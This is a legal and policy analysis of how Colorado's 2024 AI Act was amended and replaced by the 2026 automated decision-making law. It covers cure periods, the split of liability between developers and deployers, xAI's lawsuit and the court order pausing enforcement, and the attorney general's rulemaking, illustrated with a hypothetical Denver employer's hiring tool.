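Industry objections changed Colorado's law mostly after Governor Polis signed it. The bill introduced in 2024 would have given companies 60 days to fix a violation before the state could sue, but legislators dropped that period before passing the act. In 2026 they restored it and removed the presumption of reasonable care, the affirmative defense and the duty of care itself. A federal court order from April 2026 will prevent the attorney general from enforcing the new duties when they begin on January 1, 2027, unless the court lifts it.

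### What legislators changed in 2024

Senator Robert Rodriguez's original bill gave the attorney general and district attorneys "exclusive authority" to enforce it. Colorado has more than twenty district attorneys, and each could have had a different idea of how carefully an employer should test a hiring tool.

The bill also had a notice and cure rule for its first year. From July 1, 2025 through June 30, 2026, a prosecutor who thought that an opportunity to cure was "warranted" had to notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. The bill's summary described a more generous rule, which gave companies the 60 days whenever a cure was possible. Under the bill's actual wording, a prosecutor could have refused the 60 days even for a violation that was easy to fix. After the first year, prosecutors could still offer a chance to cure, and in deciding whether to do so they could consider the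 company's size, the danger to the public, and whether a human or technical error had probably caused the violation.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) made the first set of changes and kept the district attorneys' role and the cure period. By the time of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), the presumption of reasonable care mentioned only lawsuits by the attorney general.

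| | Introduced bill | Committee amendment | Signed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 |
| Enforcers | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general |
| Notice and cure | 60 days, until June 30, 2026 | 60 days, until June 30, 2026 | None |
| Framework needed for the defense | NIST framework, or a substitute | NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or a substitute | NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or a substitute |
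| Discoveries that counted for the defense | Through invited feedback, adversarial testing or red teaming | Also through internal review | Also through internal review |
| Deadline to cure under the defense | 60 days after discovery | 60 days after discovery | None |

These drafts offer some evidence on whether a company needed both standards to use the defense. In the introduced bill, the NIST framework was enough. The committee then added ISO/IEC 42001 in two places, using "and" in the defense and "or" in the section on risk management programs. This slightly supports the attorney general's side, because the committee was also making the defense easier to use by counting internal reviews and may have wanted something in return. A company's lawyers could have answered that whoever added the standard to the two lists used the wrong word in one of them.

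Removing district attorneys from enforcement addressed the risk of conflicting local enforcement, but companies worried about being punished for an honest mistake fared worse. The signed act dropped the defense's 60-day deadline and no longer required companies to send the attorney general evidence that they had mitigated any harm. But a company still had to find the violation on its own, while the introduced bill's cure period had protected companies that learned of a violation from the state. During that bill's first year, the Denver employer that lost its defense because of a reporter could still have had 60 days to fix its tool after a letter from the attorney general.

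Legislators also narrowed the bill. The introduced version required developers of general-purpose AI models to document them and required labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. The signed act contained neither requirement, which helped model developers but not employers or banks.

### Objections that remained after the signing

Polis signed the act in May 2024 but said in a statement that he worried different rules in each state would hold back innovation. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI even if a company had not intended to discriminate. Changing who could sue did not address either concern. He asked legislators to improve the act before it took effect.

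In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published a letter promising to do so. They planned to narrow the definition of AI systems and to focus on developers instead of small companies that use AI in software they buy. They also wanted to replace mandatory advance disclosures with investigations by the attorney general after something went wrong. That would have saved companies a lot of paperwork, but left the attorney general's small staff with fewer reports to help them find violations.

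Business groups also wanted stronger protection in court. Their December 2024 proposals would have turned the presumption into a guarantee for companies that had complied with the section of the act that applied to them.

As introduced, Rodriguez's 2025 bill, SB 25-318, would have repealed the duty of reasonable care, along with the presumption in the same subsection. It would also have ended companies' duty to notify the attorney general of risks of discrimination and delayed his enforcement powers until January 1, 2027. But it would have required deployers to cover more subjects in their impact assessments, including whether a system might violate labor laws.

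The 2025 bill would also have limited appeals by exempting "competitive decisions", in which choosing one person means rejecting another, such as filling a company's last open job. The 58-year-old applicant in Denver might therefore have had no right to appeal once somebody else had the job. The bill failed that spring, and in August legislators agreed only to delay the 2024 act until June 30, 2026.

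### What replaced the duty of care

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, less than two months before the old act's duties were to begin. The House passed it 57–6 and the Senate then approved the final version 34–1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's voting records. Polis signed it 13 days after it was introduced.

The 2026 law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. In the bill's first version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), material influence meant that the technology's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision and affected the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Denver employer's tool clearly meets both conditions, because recruiters interview only the applicants it scores highest. The list of consequential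 decisions no longer includes legal services, which the 2024 act covered.

A developer must give deployers documentation on the technology's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for human review. It must also tell them about material updates. The Denver employer has these main duties:

- It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a prominent public notice is enough, if applicants can reasonably find it where they deal with the employer.
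- Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the tool's role in plain language.
- If the applicant asks, it must let her see and correct her personal data and have a person review the decision.
- It must keep records for at least three years to show that it complied.

Zweifel-Keegan points out that applicants cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. The 58-year-old could correct a wrong employment date but would need the human review to challenge a low score. In the bill as introduced, the reviewer needed training and the authority to overturn the decision, and could not simply default to the tool's output.

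Under the 2026 law, deployers no longer have to run a risk management program, assess the tool's impact or review it every year, according to *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law*, an alert from the debt-collection industry group Receivables Management Association International. The law also removed the presumption and the framework defense. A company can still use the NIST framework to organize its work, but this gives it no specific legal benefit.

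### The new chance to cure

The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The provision allowing 60 days to cure a violation applies only if a cure is possible, and it expires on January 1, 2030. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill as introduced included no end date, so legislators apparently added one during the bill's quick passage.

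ArentFox Schiff notes that a company gets no cure period if its violation was "knowing or repeated". The word "repeated" could be a problem for companies because software makes the same mistake over and over. Suppose an update stops the Denver employer's system from sending explanations to 400 rejected applicants. A court calculating the penalty would probably count each missing explanation as a separate violation. If violations are counted the same way for the cure period, the second missing explanation already repeats the first, and almost no error in an automated system would qualify for a cure.

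A judge would more likely ask whether the employer had let the problem recur after learning of it. Legislators presumably wanted the cure period to apply to ordinary mistakes, and most mistakes involving these tools affect more than one person. The attorney general could still threaten to use the literal reading, which would give him an advantage in settlement talks.

If the employer's staff notice the missing explanations in March and do nothing until the attorney general writes in June, the violations after March look "knowing." The employer therefore has a reason to fix mistakes promptly once it finds them, but less reason to look for them than under the 2024 defense, which rewarded companies for finding their own violations.

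It is also unclear whether the employer could cure this violation, because the 30-day deadline for sending the explanations has passed. Sending all 400 explanations late, with an offer of human review, would probably satisfy an attorney general who wanted people to get the information. But if the attorney general treated a missed deadline as incurable, many of the law's notice duties would have no cure period in practice.

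### Dividing the blame for discrimination

The 2026 law gives the 58-year-old applicant no new right to sue, but it affects who is liable if she sues under an older discrimination law. Developers and deployers share liability under state anti-discrimination law in proportion to their fault, according to the Chinese-language news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as intended and the technology materially influenced the decision.

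Suppose the applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault for building a biased tool and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring the results. The vendor would owe her $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the vendor had gone out of business, she might collect only the employer's share. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the employer, which would then have to pursue the vendor.

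The vendor would owe nothing, however, if it had sold the tool for warehouse jobs and the employer used it to choose managers. This would be true even if the tool would have been just as biased against older warehouse workers. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their intended uses narrowly. The Denver vendor might write that recruiters should read every application and treat the score only as a guide. It could then argue that interviewing only the top tenth was misuse. The applicant's lawyers would probably cite the vendor's advertising in response, especially if it promised to save recruiters from reading applications.

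Dividing fault also does not make a vendor liable. Legislators wrote most employment discrimination laws with employers in mind, so the applicant would have to show that one of them applied to the vendor. If none did, the employer might still argue that it owed her less because the vendor was partly at fault. It isn't clear that a court would accept that argument when she could not collect the vendor's share from anyone.

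### The same employer under both laws

The missing explanations would also have violated the 2024 act, which required deployers to give reasons for adverse decisions. The table compares that violation with a case in which the employer sends every explanation but the tool unfairly marks down 400 older applicants. It assumes that each applicant counts as one violation, that the 2024 act had taken effect, and that a late explanation counts as a cure.

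| | 2024 act | 2026 law, before 2030 | 2026 law, from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing explanations, found by the attorney general | Up to $8 million; no defense | No suit if cured in 60 days, unless knowing or repeated | Up to $8 million |
| Missing explanations, found and fixed by the employer | Full defense if it also followed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Chance to cure before any suit, unless knowing or repeated | Up to $8 million; no defense |
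| All explanations sent, but the tool discriminates | Up to $8 million if the employer did not take reasonable care | No violation of this law | No violation of this law |

The 2026 law is more lenient than the 2024 act on missing explanations until 2030, when it becomes stricter. From that year, an employer that finds and fixes its own mistake will have no statutory protection. It will avoid a large penalty only if the attorney general decides not to sue or a judge imposes a small one.

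The last row matters most. Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have sued an employer for carelessly using a biased tool. The 2026 law leaves that problem to older discrimination laws. An employer can therefore comply fully with the 2026 law while its tool keeps rejecting qualified applicants over 50, though those applicants may learn that the tool was involved.

### Why businesses could accept losing the safe harbors

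The main change for businesses was that they no longer needed the safe harbors, since the 2026 law does not require reasonable care and a presumption of it would be useless. They also no longer had to prepare the impact assessments and yearly reviews that most deployers had needed to qualify for the presumption.

The cure period also suits many companies better than the affirmative defense did. An employer could pay for years of ISO audits and NIST records and still lose the defense because an applicant's lawyer found the problem first. It can use the cure period without any preparation, and it only has to spend money on a violation if the attorney general notices. A company that manages AI risk well benefits less from the change, because it now gets the same 60 days as a competitor that never tested its tool.

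Developers gained from the rule on intended uses, and the attorney general can no longer sue them for failing to take reasonable care against discrimination. The main weakness of the bargain for businesses is that the cure period ends. They will probably ask legislators to extend the period before 2030, and they seem to have a fair chance, given Colorado's record of rewriting this law.

### What consumer groups gained and lost

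Consumer groups preserved consumers' rights to be told about AI, correct data and ask for human review. The 2026 law applies to companies of any size and to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. Covering small companies changes less than it seems, because the 2024 act's small-business exemption mostly excused them from duties that no longer exist. A property manager with 20 employees had to notify tenants under the old act and still must.

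The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes Rodriguez as saying that people who lose a job or home through automated decisions "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The 2026 law may not require companies to disclose those criteria. The 2024 act required a company to state its main reasons for an adverse decision, while the official summary of the 2026 law mentions only a description of the technology's role. An employer could perhaps write that its software ranked the applicant below the cutoff without explaining why. The attorney general must write rules on these explanations, and much of their value to consumers depends on what those rules require.

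The larger loss is that the 2026 law doesn't require anyone to check for discrimination. The attorney general could have inspected the impact assessments required by the 2024 act, and applicants' lawyers could have requested them in a lawsuit. The records that deployers must now keep may be much less revealing. The bill as introduced gave software version numbers and change logs as examples. These could help show which version of the tool scored an applicant, but not whether its scores were fair.

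In October 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Weiser's department to strengthen its draft rules. Weiser can require clearer explanations, but he would have trouble using a rule to restore the duty of care that legislators had just repealed.

### xAI's lawsuit and the order against enforcement

On April 9, 2026, while the 2024 act was still law, xAI sued Weiser in federal court. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes claims under the First Amendment, the Dormant Commerce Clause (which limits how far states can burden interstate trade), and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act would force developers to redesign their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, in the federal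 government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order on such laws.

Weiser offered little resistance at this stage. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as "already skeptical" of the act, and he had asked legislators the year before to delay it. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that he and the plaintiffs filed a joint motion on April 24 to pause enforcement. According to the motion, he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules.

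#### Whether the order covers the 2026 law

The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued on April 27, applies to the 2024 act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it that legislators enacted that session, so it covers the 2026 law.

A court would almost certainly find that SB 26-189 was "enacted during" the session, because legislators passed it then and the parties plainly had this replacement in mind. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* calls it the first bill Polis signed after the session, which leaves one small textual argument that it was not.

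The order protects every company, not just xAI. It does more than delay lawsuits, because it covers any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. If he adopted them on December 18, 2026, xAI would have until January 15, 2027. If the court then ruled on April 30, the order would cover violations through May 14.

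On those dates, if the Denver employer sent no explanations from January through May 14, the attorney general could never penalize it for that period, even after the order stopped blocking new cases. He could act only on explanations it failed to send afterward. The law would take effect on January 1 as planned, but companies would have little reason to fear penalties for violations during those months, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

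The US District Court for the District of Colorado did not specify what would happen if xAI never filed its request. Read literally, the order would then last indefinitely, because no ruling would end it. xAI might not file, since the 2026 law removed the duty it had mainly attacked, and the company may decide that the new notices are not worth challenging. If xAI missed its deadline or dropped the case, the attorney general would have good grounds to ask the court to lift the order.

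#### Could one agreement suspend a law?

Judge Chung granted the motion in a two-page order without deciding whether the act was constitutional. He found that the pause would save the parties money, would not harm anyone outside the case, and was in the public interest. The order is good evidence that an agreement with a law's sole enforcer can suspend enforcement. Under Rodriguez's original bill, a district attorney could have continued to enforce the law, because the order names only Weiser, the only defendant.

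Weiser could have declined to bring cases without any agreement, as prosecutors often do, but he or his successor could have reversed that decision later. The order gives companies much firmer protection. It probably binds the next attorney general too, because a court order against an official in that role normally carries over to their successor.

The finding that nobody outside the case would be harmed was reasonable for the 2024 act, which legislators replaced before its duties began. The finding is harder to accept for the 2026 law. An applicant who gets no explanation in February 2027 cannot sue under that law, nobody can sue on her behalf, and she may not know enough to bring a discrimination claim under an older law.

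Such an agreement has limits. Weiser needed a judge's approval, and he could not cancel the companies' duties. Many companies will fulfill those duties anyway because their lawyers or customers insist. Legislators could also have let another official enforce the law, but chose not to in May.

### The rules and the promise of lenient enforcement

Weiser's department must adopt rules on explanations of adverse decisions by January 1, 2027. It published a first draft in August 2026. The department said on the Colorado Attorney General's website that it would publish a revised draft by September 23, but the revision is dated October 6. That left less than three months to hold a hearing, consider comments and finish the rules before companies had to follow them.

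The department has also been working out when a technology has more than a trivial influence on a decision. 葉 reports that the department asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold. A low threshold could cover an employer whose recruiters glance at a score after reading the whole application. A high one might exclude that employer and encourage others to claim that their recruiters barely look at the scores.

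At the October 26 hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quoted a promise in the October draft's cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies were coming into compliance.

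Crenshaw objected that this promise did not bind future enforcement decisions or define those words. The objection is stronger because Weiser leaves office in January 2027, soon after the duties begin, and his successor could ignore the letter. The chamber asked Weiser to delay the duties in the rules until at least a year after the final rules were published, provide a grace period, or phase the duties in. If he lacked the authority to delay them, it wanted him to write the promise into the rules. A successor could still have changed such a rule, but normally only after giving notice and taking public comments.

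The chamber also asked for a rule defining "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. This would sensibly preserve the cure period for a company whose software made the same innocent mistake 400 times in a day. But a company might call a failure "isolated" even if it affected thousands of people and basic testing would have caught it. A better rule might require the company to show that it had not known about the failure and had fixed it promptly for everyone affected.

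The promise to focus on the worst cases matters less for now because the court order blocks enforcement even in those cases. The promise could become important after the order ends, though it would mostly spare companies that could have cured their violations anyway. It would most help companies with repeated but unintentional violations, because the statute gives them no cure period.

Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026. Until he or his successor adopts them, xAI's 28-day period to ask for an injunction does not begin, and the order remains in place.
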